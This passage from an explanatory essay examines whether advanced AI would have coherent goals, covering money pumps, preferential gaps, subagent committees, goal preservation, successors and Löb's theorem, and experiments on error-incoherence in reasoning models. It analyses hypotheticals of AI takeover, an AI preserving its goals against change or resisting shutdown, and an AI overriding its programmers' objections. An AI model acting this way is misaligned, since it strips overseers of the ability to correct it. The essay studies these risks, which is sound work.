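- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: adding the same third possibility to both sides doesn't change a preference. Someone who prefers Rome to Paris also prefers a 10% chance of Rome to a 10% chance of Paris, if they stay at home otherwise.
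- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is good enough to beat Y, and some other gamble between them is bad enough to lose to Y.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose probability-weighted average is always higher for the lottery the agent prefers. Economists call such an agent an expected utility maximiser. Suppose X has a utility of 10, Y of 4 and Z of 0. A gamble that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise has an expected utility of 10p, so the agent prefers the gamble to getting Y for certain whenever p is above 0.4.

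The theorem doesn't require the agent to calculate any of this. The numbers summarise its preferences and need not correspond to anything in its machinery. The theorem also doesn't involve trades or losses, so it gives an agent whose preferences don't meet its conditions no reason to change them. Any such reason has to come from arguments like the money pump.

### Any behaviour fits some utility function

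Even an agent that maximises expected utility might not have a purpose in the ordinary sense. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this point in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). A robot that does nothing but twitch maximises utility perfectly if its utility function assigns 1 to the exact series of twitches it performs and 0 to every other history of the world. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* states the general result that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could rank that history above all others.

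The same trick works for the agent in the money pump. The agent may value having C at noon, B at one o'clock and A at two, and consider 3 dollars a fair price for that sequence. Its trades are then consistent. To call them a mistake, an observer has to assume that the agent cares only about what it holds at the end and how much money it has left.

Defenders mostly accept Shah's logic but think it leaves something out. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls his argument technically sound but holds that it overlooks an important connection between the axioms and goal-directed behaviour. Restricting what the utility function can depend on can restore some content to the theorem. If only final holdings count, for example, no utility function fits the agent with circular preferences. But the theorem can't show that a future AI would care about outcomes of that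 sort, so this would need a separate argument.

Training might make an AI care about outcomes. A later commenter on Shah's post granted that the case for dangerous AI needs a separate argument that outcomes matter to the agent, and based one on how developers now reward models for results, especially in reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. This is a decent argument, but it depends on facts about training, so it supports a less general claim about superintelligence than Omohundro's, which was supposed to hold for almost any self-improving system.

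In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) argued against Shah for the weaker conclusion that a system that already has some tendency to pursue outcomes may come under pressure to pursue them more consistently. This argument doesn't require every agent to have goals, but it does depend on the pressure being strong.

### Whether an AI would avoid exploitation

The full argument from exploitation to consistency depends on the idea of a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Ending with A and 97 dollars is dominated by keeping A and 100 dollars. In Thornley's reconstruction, the argument runs:

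1. Unless an agent's choices fit the maximisation of expected utility, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI will act as an expected utility maximiser.

The philosopher Adam Bales doubts that advanced AI would always avoid such losses. His paper *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, as summarised by Harris for the Global Priorities Institute, gives the example of company boards. Boards operate in a competitive world, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y. The board then prefers X to Y (Alice and Carol's votes), Y to Z (Alice and Bob's), and Z to X (Bob and Carol's). In principle, a trader could exploit this board exactly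 as in the example with dollars.

Companies survive anyway, presumably because nobody makes them the right series of offers or because the benefits of majority voting outweigh the occasional loss. The same could be true of an AI. It gains nothing from being safe from a money pump that nobody will ever build, and that safety may be hard to achieve, since checking every possible choice for consistency takes an unmanageable amount of computation. The AI could still lose money to anyone who understands the stock market better, so if its time is limited, it might do better to study finance than to make its preferences consistent.

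A defender could answer that circular preferences can waste an agent's resources even when no trader exploits them. An AI that moved its equipment from site A to site C, then to B, then back to A would waste fuel. The more the AI did, the more it would lose this way, and the more it would gain by noticing the circle. This reply works well for circles that an agent actually goes around, but it gives less reason to think the agent would fix inconsistencies among choices it never faces.

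Bales also finds a gap in the argument for the continuity axiom. An AI might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, and the same to avoid any smaller risk, however small. This AI would violate continuity, so it wouldn't maximise expected utility. But each penny reduces its risk, so no series of trades guarantees it a loss. An AI could therefore be immune to exploitation without maximising expected utility.

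Bales's objections do not rule out the weaker claim that an AI will come close to avoiding being exploited where this is likely to happen, such as in its dealings with people and other agents. That would make it more consistent than it would otherwise be, by an unknown amount.

### How much consistency the pressure would produce

Grace later questioned how far the pressure towards consistent preferences that she had defended would go. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), her list of gaps in the usual case for catastrophe, notes that full utility maximisation takes more computation than any physical system could perform. Everything with goals is therefore what she calls a pseudo-agent, which pushes towards certain outcomes without taking every opportunity to bring them about. Pseudo-agents range from something like a thermostat to something like a system that would keep a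 room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, paying for research and building a mining empire.

She thinks many useful machines could stay well short of that end. A housekeeping robot built from a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north when it is in the hallway, might reliably tidy the house. But it wouldn't look for strange new ways to make the house tidier, and it would be under no pressure to become more consistent unless some of its reflexes happened to make it examine itself.

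Buyers may prefer a weaker kind of goal-directedness. They want a system that can take an objective and work out the steps, and the weaker kind provides part of that ability. If a thorough maximiser does serious damage whenever its goal is slightly wrong, buyers have a reason to choose something less goal-directed. Grace compares them to employers, who often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

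This is not necessarily reassuring, because weaker goal-directedness may be enough to make a system dangerous as well as useful. Grace concedes that humans already resemble utility maximisers closely enough to be alarming, though they may not be very far along the range of goal-directedness. The risk therefore depends on how quickly the pressure makes a given system more consistent and how consistent a system must be to cause a disaster, both of which are unknown.

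Trying to correct an inconsistency doesn't always reduce it. Grace describes an agent that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. But its preferences still run in a circle from apples to bananas to oranges to pears and back to apples. Grace guesses that such attempts succeed more often than they fail.

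### Preferences with gaps

Thornley disputes an earlier step in the argument, the claim that any agent who isn't an expected utility maximiser is liable to pursue dominated strategies. Writers often say that "coherence theorems" prove this, but he examined the theorems they cite and found that none does. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about dominated strategies. The "Dutch book" arguments, in which a bettor accepts bets that guarantee a loss, constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

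Gustafsson's book offers a money-pump argument for each axiom, but its arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. Its conclusions also concern what rationality requires of an agent, not what a future AI will do. According to Thornley, Omohundro's derivation has the same gap because it does not address completeness.

In a long reply under the essay, a commenter objected that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" so narrowly that nothing could qualify, and offered a short theorem. Suppose an agent has a price it would pay for every possible switch between two situations, and no loop of switches costs it money overall. Then if it would pay to go from the first situation to the second, and from the second to the third, it would not go from the third back to the first for nothing. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only circular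 preferences, and that it assumes completeness by giving the agent a price for every switch. The two ended up agreeing on nearly all the mathematics but disagreeing about whether earlier writers had made a serious error or merely left out an assumption.

That assumption matters because an agent can lack a preference between two things in more than one way. Someone offered two pots of 10 dollars is indifferent, and will take whichever pot gains an extra dollar. Someone offered a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album may be unable to choose, and adding a dollar to the egg may not change that. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. A utility function can't represent it, because the album would need the same number as both the egg alone and the egg with a dollar. That would make the extra dollar worthless to someone who in fact wants it.

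An agent has a preferential gap between two items if it prefers neither and still prefers neither when one is made slightly better or worse. Such an agent seems open to a money pump, a series of trades that loses it money and gives it nothing in return. Suppose it has a gap of this kind between an egg and an album. It starts with the egg, swaps it for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg minus a dollar, because it doesn't consider what it gets in either trade worse than what it gives up. It ends up with the egg it started with and one dollar less.

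Thornley's solution is for the agent never to take an option that is worse than one it has turned down. After giving up the egg, the agent keeps the album and refuses the egg minus a dollar. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it had no preference between the album and the cheaper egg. An agent with circular preferences, by contrast, could avoid the loss only by refusing a swap that it wanted. Thornley shows that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. If it lacks that knowledge or foresight, he says, the loss may be due to its ignorance rather than its preferences.

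One reply is that such an agent's preferences are incomplete only on the inside. Each choice commits it to something, so to an observer it seems to fill in its preferences as it goes along. But it can still behave differently from an agent with complete preferences. Without breaking the rule, it could swap the egg for the album, swap back, and then refuse to trade the egg for the album plus a dollar. An agent with complete preferences that made the first two swaps would have to value the egg and the album equally, so it would accept the third.

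This argument refutes the proof that an unexploitable AI must have complete preferences. But it gives no reason to think a superintelligence would have incomplete preferences, and some readers found it hard to imagine a powerful, economically useful system with them.

### A committee whose members hold vetoes

John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, used financial markets as an example in his essay *Why Subagents?*. Traders who each maximise their own utility can form a market that nobody can exploit, although the market as a whole doesn't maximise anything. He argued that any unexploitable system with incomplete preferences could be viewed as a committee of utility maximisers. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which he wrote with a colleague, recalls this argument.

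The later essay illustrates such a committee with two people, David and John, who share a pizza. Either can veto a change of topping. Their utilities are:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. Both accept a change from mushroom to pepperoni. No series of trades can bring them back to where they started, because every change they accept makes both of them better off. Yet no single utility function describes the pair. They have no preference between mushroom and anchovy, or between anchovy and pepperoni. If that meant the toppings had equal value, mushroom would also equal pepperoni, but they prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

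So a system can be safe from money pumps even if its parts have different goals. If researchers tried for years to pump an AI and failed, they still wouldn't know whether its choices came from one set of goals or from several sets that block one another. They also couldn't infer from gaps in its preferences that it contained a committee. Wentworth argues only that its choices could be described as a committee's, and a single mechanism with the same habits would also fit that description.

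Wentworth has since changed his mind about whether such a committee would last. The two members lose opportunities by blocking each other, and they could both gain from a contract. Suppose they expect 50 chances to change mushroom to anchovy, which John would veto, and 100 chances to change anchovy to pepperoni, which David would veto. John agrees to give up his veto, and a coin toss decides whether David gives up his. On average, 50 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and 50 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. David gains 2 points on each of the first 50 and loses 1 on each of the others, while John loses 1 and gains 2, so each comes out 50 points ahead on average.

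Once the subagents have signed a contract, their joint choices fit a single utility function. *Why Not Subagents?* generalises this, claiming that groups of utility maximisers have an incentive to make contracts until they act as one, and that a single agent with gaps in its preferences has an incentive to fill them. This may be the best reply that defenders have, because it derives unity from the interests of the divided parts and doesn't require an outside exploiter.

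The essay presents the argument as a sketch and lists several of its weaknesses. The argument requires the members to agree about which offers are likely. If John expects few chances to change anchovy to pepperoni, the contract looks like a bad deal to him. The members also have to settle on one contract among many, and bargaining can break down. Finally, someone has to be able to enforce the contract, since David would want his veto back once the mushroom pizzas are gone.

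Thornley objects that the members need the contract only because they judge each change separately. If they looked ahead and saw that anchovy would lead to pepperoni, they could accept both changes and otherwise keep their vetoes. Wentworth answers that even a far-sighted agent rarely knows which offers will come. Thornley replies that an uncertain agent can treat each option as a gamble, and its preferences between gambles can have gaps too. Neither has shown how often a realistic agent would gain by filling the gaps in its preferences, and this probably depends on how predictable its offers are.

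In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley proposes that developers train AI agents to have incomplete preferences, so that the agents stay useful but don't resist being switched off. If this worked, complete preferences would be partly a design choice rather than an automatic result of intelligence. *Why Not Subagents?* warns that such agents might complete their preferences on their own, which Thornley admits is a serious problem for his plan. An agent that prefers X to Y has a reason to keep that preference, because losing it would lead to choices it now dislikes, but an agent with a gap between X and Y may have no reason to preserve the gap.

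## Whether self-improvement removes internal conflict or creates it

A system that can rewrite itself could remove its own internal conflicts, but it could also create copies and successors that disagree with it. Which happens depends largely on how people build the system, and most arguments on either side assume a particular design.

### Why an agent would keep its goals

The case for unity starts from goal preservation, an agent's tendency to stop its present goals from being changed. Bostrom (2012) gave the standard argument in *The Superintelligent Will*. He separates final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which are steps towards something else. An agent will do more to achieve a final goal in future if it still has that goal then, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to the goal, whatever the goal is.

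Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which considers switching to the goal of preserving ecosystems. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips each would produce. It would make fewer paperclips if it switched, so it keeps its original goal.

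An AI may sometimes have reason to change its final goals. Häggström imagines a paperclip-maximizing AI that meets a stronger AI. The stronger AI offers to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the first AI changes its goal, and threatens to destroy the first AI and every paperclip it can find if the first AI refuses. The first AI should agree by its own standard. Bostrom lists four reasons for an agent to change its final goals. It may want to win the trust of partners who can inspect its goals, or others may care what its goals are. It may have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Or part of its utility function may matter so rarely that it isn't worth the resources needed to store it.

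The argument assumes that the agent's final goals are already consistent. If two of them conflict, each gives the agent a reason to keep that goal and delete the other. A system that values both speed and accuracy, for example, would finish jobs faster if it stopped caring about errors and catch more errors if it stopped caring about speed. Goal preservation alone could therefore entrench a conflict. To resolve it, the system needs a way to weigh the goals against each other, such as Omohundro's single scale or a contract between the members of a committee with vetoes.

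Self-modification could make such a contract easier to enforce. Bostrom suggests that agents could make keeping their earlier commitments a final goal and let others verify that they had done so, which human negotiators can't do. But this requires outsiders to be able to read an agent's goals from its code. That might be feasible for a program with an explicit utility function, but it is much harder for a neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers.

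Bostrom also doubted that an agent would remove every inconsistency it found. His reason, much like Bales's, was that an agent that never bets loses little by having incoherent beliefs. So a system that can edit out its conflicts has a reason to remove those that do it significant harm and leave the rest.

### Whether copies would cooperate

Copies of an AI would start with the same goals, whereas employees of a company have careers to protect, and some hide their mistakes or leak secrets. The copies could also share what they had learned without meetings or manuals. A million copies might therefore pursue one plan far better than a company of a million people. Bostrom imagines software agents that swap memories, download skills and change their own personalities. He suggests that a population of them might be more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate persons, and that it might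 make more sense to tell agents apart by their final values than by their bodies or memories.

This argument depends on copies with the same code having the same goals, which is true only if the goals don't refer to the copy that holds them. The goal "that there be many paperclips" is the same for every copy, and any of them would accept deletion if that led to more paperclips. But "that I make many paperclips" is a different goal for each copy, so copies that were short of wire would compete for it, like the two instances each told to get computing power for itself. "Keep me running" and "increase the reward I receive" also differ from copy to copy. A designer who wants copies to cooperate therefore has to make sure that none of their goals refers, even implicitly, to the copy that holds it.

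Copies may also work for different people. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical in which three AI reservation systems compete for restaurant tables in San Francisco. They make phantom bookings to secure tables for their own users, and the restaurants' AI systems respond by overbooking. Hundreds of people go without dinner while tables stand empty, although every system has done its job perfectly. The same conflict could arise if the three reservation systems were copies of one model, because it comes from their users' interests.

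Trivedi and colleagues argue that greater capability could make this problem worse, because a more capable system exploits patterns in people's behaviour more thoroughly and so gives them a stronger reason to change it. Their criticism applies to systems that developers train in a fixed world and then release among people and machines that react to them. A system that trained alongside others from the start might do better.

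Copies of an AI can disagree about what to do even if they have identical goals that aren't about themselves. Suppose two copies want to cure as many patients as possible. One has seen a drug work in 9 cases out of 10, and the other has seen it work in 3 out of 10. They will give opposite advice until they pool their records, which together show 12 successes in 20 cases. Disagreements like this disappear if the copies can exchange evidence and trust what they receive.

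Copies whose experiences had changed their goals would be harder to reconcile. Today's language models have some protection against this. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, notes that a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, stay frozen after training. Two instances of a model differ only in the text they have received, and deleting that text removes the difference. A superintelligence that kept learning would not have this protection.

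Small differences among copies could also spread through selection. *Can Intelligence Explode?* predicts that free agents in a virtual world will evolve greater intelligence as they compete for computing power. Suppose one copy in a thousand has a quirk that makes its descendants multiply 10% faster each month than the other copies. After about six years, they will be half the population, whether or not the quirk helps with the original goal. This can happen only if copying errors survive and the copies control their own reproduction. A developer, or the first AI, could prevent both by checking every copy against the original. The paper treats a world with a single inhabitant or a tightly controlled society as a separate case.

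### Trusting a stronger successor

A successor poses a harder problem than a copy because it has to differ from the AI that builds it. That AI must make the successor more capable without changing its goals, which is the same alignment problem people face when they build AI.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Marcello Herreshoff studied a mathematical version of this problem in a 2013 paper on "tiling agents". A design tiles if an agent built that way would approve of building another like itself, which would approve of building another, and so on, like tiles across a floor. The agent in the paper acts only when it can prove that the action serves its goal. It has to decide whether to build a successor that follows the same rule but has more computing power, and so can find proofs that the original can't.

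The original can't check all of the successor's future acts one by one, because predicting them would take the successor's abilities. So it has to reason about them in general:

1. The successor will act only when it has proved that the act is good.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. So everything the successor does will be good.

The original can't establish step 2 if the successor uses the same rules of proof. Suppose the original could prove that everything its rules prove is true. Then it could prove that if its rules prove 1 = 2, then 1 = 2. Since it also knows that 1 does not equal 2, it could conclude that its rules never prove 1 = 2, which means that they are consistent. But Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent set of rules that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem extends this result by showing that such rules can prove "if these rules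 prove P, then P is true" only when they already prove P.

The first agent can prove that some weaker set of rules is reliable, but its successor then has to use those weaker rules, the next successor still weaker ones, and so on. If the first agent's rules allow five such steps down, the fifth successor can't approve of building another. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways around the problem, each with drawbacks.

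These theorems only rule out a certain kind of proof, so Palladium goes too far in taking them to suggest that stable rational agency may be mathematically impossible. Mathematicians trust arithmetic even though it can't prove its own consistency, and an agent that acted on good evidence could similarly trust a successor after testing it. Current language models don't choose their actions by proof anyway.

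Löb's theorem can even help agents cooperate. Palladium mentions the hope that two agents able to read each other's code could each prove that the other will cooperate. Suppose two programs each cooperate if they can prove that the other will. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each program would find it and cooperate. The rules of proof can prove this if-then statement, so by Löb's theorem they also prove that both cooperate. Both programs therefore cooperate instead of waiting for each other forever. This works for a single choice that both agents understand, but it doesn't guarantee that a successor will act well in situations that nobody has foreseen.

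An agent that relies on evidence still runs some risk, because a successor cleverer than its tester might pass every test despite having different goals. The risk accumulates with each generation. Suppose reaching superintelligence takes 49 generations, as in the earlier example. If each generation independently has a 1% chance of ending up with importantly different goals, the chance that this happens at least once is about 39%.

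The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that AI may not want to improve itself. People fear an AI more intelligent than they are because it might have different goals and the power to achieve them. An AI considering whether to build a more intelligent AI has the same reason to fear it. If people would be wise to wait until they know how to control such a system, so would the AI. Salib therefore expects many AIs capable of self-improvement to choose not to do it.

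His argument assumes that the AI cares about its future, sees the danger, hasn't solved the alignment problem, and can decide whether the improvement goes ahead. Each assumption could be false. An AI might understand its own design well enough to pass on its goals, or accept the risk because a rival was about to overtake it. Its developers might build the successor without asking it. Some improvements, such as running the same program on faster chips, might be unlikely to change its goals.

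But if Salib is right, the takeover scenario is harder to support, because it requires both runaway progress and unity. The more an AI cares about preserving its goals, the more reason it has to avoid building the successors that would lead to superintelligence. An AI that doesn't care would improve itself more readily, but its successors would be less certain to share its goals.

### Minds made of parts

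Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) describes the human mind as many simple processes, none of them intelligent by itself. In a child playing with blocks, one process pushes the child to build a tower, another to knock it down, and both belong to a larger process that keeps the child playing. If the two conflict for too long, the larger process weakens, and hunger or tiredness takes over. A mind like this can act effectively without fully resolving its conflicts. An AI would resemble it only if developers built the system from parts that each work toward their own outcome, or if training produced such parts.

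Heylighen argues that a truly intelligent AI would need conflicting values. Evolution gave animals many separate ways of judging a situation, including taste, pain and fear, and nothing in the body combines them into a single score. Their behavior is therefore often inconsistent. For example, a hungry person eats without restraint, then remembers wanting to lose weight once they are less hungry. Heylighen thinks this conflict makes people adaptable because competing values keep one another from extremes. A value that was overridden earlier can also take over when the situation changes, as when an animal approaching something hears a twig crack and flees.

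Heylighen also argues that an agent with a single utility function could not cope with the number of possibilities. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, so a game of 60 turns has about 4 × 10^88 possible sequences, more than there are particles in the universe. In the real world there is no limit to what could happen next. Values let an agent ignore nearly all of these possibilities and concentrate on the few that matter. He argues that an AI that gave up its many values for one would become less creative and less intelligent, so a superintelligence would have no reason to do it.

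Chess fits Heylighen's argument poorly, because the best chess programs have one goal, to win, and they beat every human player. They don't examine every sequence of moves, but estimate which positions look promising, and all of those estimates serve the same goal. So an agent needs shortcuts, but they don't have to come from conflicting final goals. Heylighen treats chess as a well-structured problem, unlike most real decisions, and open-ended situations may require several final goals. But his main evidence for this is that evolved animals have them.

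His other evidence is that language models absorb the varied values of the people whose writing they learn from. This is a reasonable description of pretraining. But later training that rewards a model only for results could narrow those values, and an AI that designed its own successors might not train them on human writing at all.

Evans and colleagues also expect intelligence to remain plural. They base their account of debates inside reasoning models on *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), a study of models such as DeepSeek-R1. They say that nobody trained the models to debate, and that the habit grew when developers rewarded them only for correct answers. The researchers also deliberately strengthened the debates, and took the result as evidence that the debates make the models more accurate.

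In the much larger system that Evans and colleagues imagine, agents divide up work in this way at every level. An agent that gets stuck on its part of a problem creates a group of its own, which dissolves once it has solved that part. To make billions of such agents work together, people would build institutions with defined roles, like a court, which can function whoever the judge is.

But these agents disagree about answers, and they could do so while sharing a final goal. A company that pays someone to find faults in its plans isn't divided about what it wants. Evans and colleagues also cite the major transitions in evolution as precedents. In one of these, single cells joined to form animals. An animal's body suppresses competition among its cells, and cancer develops when it fails to. So an intelligence explosion made of many interacting agents could still produce something that acts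 as a unit.

Palladium explains how parts that share the same values could become rivals. Suppose a ruler doesn't know whether an industrial or an ecological economy would work better, and the only way to find out is to build both. The two projects then compete for land, materials and workers. Armies, intelligence agencies and cities likewise develop interests of their own, and a world ruler has no outside enemy that could force them to cooperate.

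This explanation is plausible for states, where officials have careers and loyalties that depend on their own branch. The parts of an AI would become rivals in the same way only if something tied each part's goals to its own project. Otherwise, the part running the losing project could hand its resources to the winner. A designer could create that tie by accident, for instance by rewarding each part for its own project's success.

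### When a goal conflicts with what the system knows

Some critics think intelligence itself would resolve an AI's conflicts in favour of sensible goals. Loosemore, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, considers a superintelligence whose programmers told it to maximise human happiness. It decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in pleasure, and ignores the programmers' objections. This AI must know its reasoning is fallible, because its concepts are vague and it often has to cut its searches short, yet it treats its conclusion about the drip as beyond doubt.

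Loosemore thinks that a system with such a contradiction at its core would have made similar mistakes throughout its development and would never have become superintelligent. If it got close, he thinks it would notice the contradiction and recommend a different design for itself. The new design would balance many weak constraints, as he believes the human brain does, instead of following an explicit list of goals. He thinks this change would remove the conflict and make the system more stable and probably safer.

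Readers replied under the essay that the AI need not contradict itself. If its programmers meant to give it one goal but coded another, the AI can know exactly what they meant and still pursue the coded goal. Loosemore answered that they were only repeating the view he had refuted. But the readers are right about an AI with a fixed goal, because understanding what its programmers wanted would not change that goal.

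Loosemore's argument works better for an AI that treats its goal as an estimate of what people want. For that AI, the programmers' objections are evidence that the estimate is wrong. He also points out that developers could make an AI check its plans with them before acting. Yudkowsky had warned that an AI whose goal was to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore replied that the AI should ask them first. That is a good answer if asking is a fixed requirement, but it fails if the AI only wants their approval.

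The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raised a related objection in 2021. The usual argument for catastrophe has two premises: a superintelligent AI would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. Müller and Cannon think "intelligence" means something different in each premise. In the first, it means surpassing people at nearly everything, which should include thinking about whether a goal is worth having. In the second, it means skill in achieving a given goal. If an AI built to win at Go can work out that robbing a bank and bribing its opponent would help, they ask, why couldn't it also work out that killing everyone would be bad?

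Häggström answers that an AI can consider a thought without accepting it or caring about it. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone might not be bad. If it means "causes suffering", the AI can agree that killing everyone is bad and still care only about Go. But he admits that the AI would give up its goal if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels an agent to act on them. Häggström is sceptical that all three conditions hold, but he concedes that his defence is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable goals such as maximising paperclips are possible.

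Both sides treat the original goal as clear, but Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that most goals aren't. An AI that wants to maximise paperclips has to decide whether a clip 20 nanometres long counts, and whether anything counts as a paperclip if nobody is left to use it. Programmers can't settle every such question in advance, so the AI has to learn what its goal is by looking for a version that fits its other goals and its beliefs about the world. For an AI built this way, removing inconsistencies is part of working out what it wants.

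Its goals must also be consistent over time. Petersen borrows an example from the philosopher Sharon Street about a woman, Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic, but she knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel. She seems more like two opposed agents than one agent with odd tastes, because she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital.

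To avoid this kind of conflict, an AI has to plan together with its future selves. But software can split and duplicate, so there is no sharp line between an AI's future selves and its other descendants. Petersen extends the argument backwards to the AI's designers, whose purposes it carries on, and from them to everyone else. An AI that tried to reconcile all these goals would be doing something very close to ethical reasoning. He gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical.

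The argument is weakest where it steps back from the AI's own goals to its designers' intentions. An AI could understand what its designers wanted without wanting it too, just as a person can with their parents' wishes for them. Petersen grants that a cruel agent might be perfectly consistent. He also grants that his argument fails for an AI with a simple goal that programmers can specify exactly, such as making paperclips of a given alloy, shape and size.

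Häggström suggests picturing the goals of a self-modifying AI as a path through the space of all possible goals. If goal preservation always worked, the path could stop almost anywhere, usually where it began. If moral truth compelled every intelligent agent, all paths would end in the same place. There might be several stopping points, and the AI's starting goals would determine which one it reached. Or there might be none, and its goals would never stop changing. In that case, each generation of the AI might have no internal conflict but still be in conflict with the generations before and after it.

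## Experiments on how consistent AI models are

Researchers have tested existing models for inconsistent behavior, inconsistent preferences and competing internal parts. In one set of experiments, models' mistakes became less consistent as tasks got longer, but in another, larger models had more consistent preferences.

### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

An AI can fail in the same way every time, or in a different way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of a model's error is of each kind. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers, and the work tests the suspicion from his blog post that smart AI would be a hot mess. They started from a standard formula in statistics:

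error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right answer. Variance measures how widely its individual answers scatter around that average. The researchers then defined error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes on every attempt, and close to 1 if nearly all of its error is scatter around the right answer.

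Suppose a model attempts a programming task 30 times, and an automatic test scores each attempt 1 if the code works and 0 if it doesn't. If the model passes 15 times, its average score is 0.5. That is 0.5 away from the correct score of 1, so the squared bias is 0.25. Every attempt is also 0.5 away from the average, so the variance is 0.25 too.

| Attempts passed, out of 30 | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
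|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 27 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

For a single test like this, error-incoherence is the pass rate. If the model fails a test every time, all of its error counts as bias, whether it is aiming at the wrong thing or can't do the task. Over many tests, the researchers divide the total variance by the total error. A model that always passes one test and always fails another therefore has an error-incoherence of 0 for the pair.

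### What Hägele and colleagues tested

The models were Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. All of them are reasoning models, and they were among the leading ones in the summer of 2025, when the team did the research. The tasks were:

- Multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The team used 5,700 questions from MMLU.
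- The 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, where an agent has to fix a fault in real software and automatic tests check the result.
- Safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The models answered these both as multiple choice and in their own words.

The team collected at least 30 answers to every question. For GPQA and MMLU, they put ten different sets of sample questions before the real one and collected three answers with each set. On these tests, Sonnet 4 and the OpenAI models gave a probability for each option instead of choosing one, so their answers could reflect uncertainty.

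### Longer reasoning, less consistent errors

For each model, the researchers sorted the questions by how much the model wrote on average before answering, and divided them into equal groups. Error-incoherence was higher in the groups with longer reasoning. On SWE-bench, it was also higher when agents took more actions. In the Qwen3 family, models of every size had nearly the same error-incoherence at a given reasoning length, even though the larger ones got more questions right.

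Questions that take more reasoning are usually harder, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check this, the researchers split the answers to each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Accuracy was about the same in both groups, but errors were much less consistent in the group with more reasoning. This is probably the most informative result in the paper, because the comparison holds the question fixed.

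Long reasoning may not cause the inconsistency that accompanies it, since a model that has already gone wrong may also write more. When the researchers gave models a larger budget for reasoning, accuracy rose, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This suggests that unusually long reasoning is at least partly a result of the model going wrong.

### Larger models

To study the effect of size, the team compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a network). They used the length of the largest model's reasoning as a stand-in for difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As model size increased, error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. The Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families mostly followed the same pattern on MMLU, but Llama 3's error-incoherence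 didn't rise on the hardest questions.

The table above suggests a simple explanation for both trends. If a small model always fails a hard question and a larger one sometimes gets it right, error-incoherence rises because the failure is no longer consistent. On easy questions, a larger model may make very few occasional mistakes, so most of its remaining errors are on a few questions it always gets wrong. Neither change would be evidence about the model's goals.

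The researchers also built a toy version of a goal-seeking AI. They trained small networks, of 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface in four dimensions. The training data came from 20,000 of the program's paths. Each network then started from 4,096 points and took 2,048 steps by itself. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the right target before they learned to move towards it reliably.

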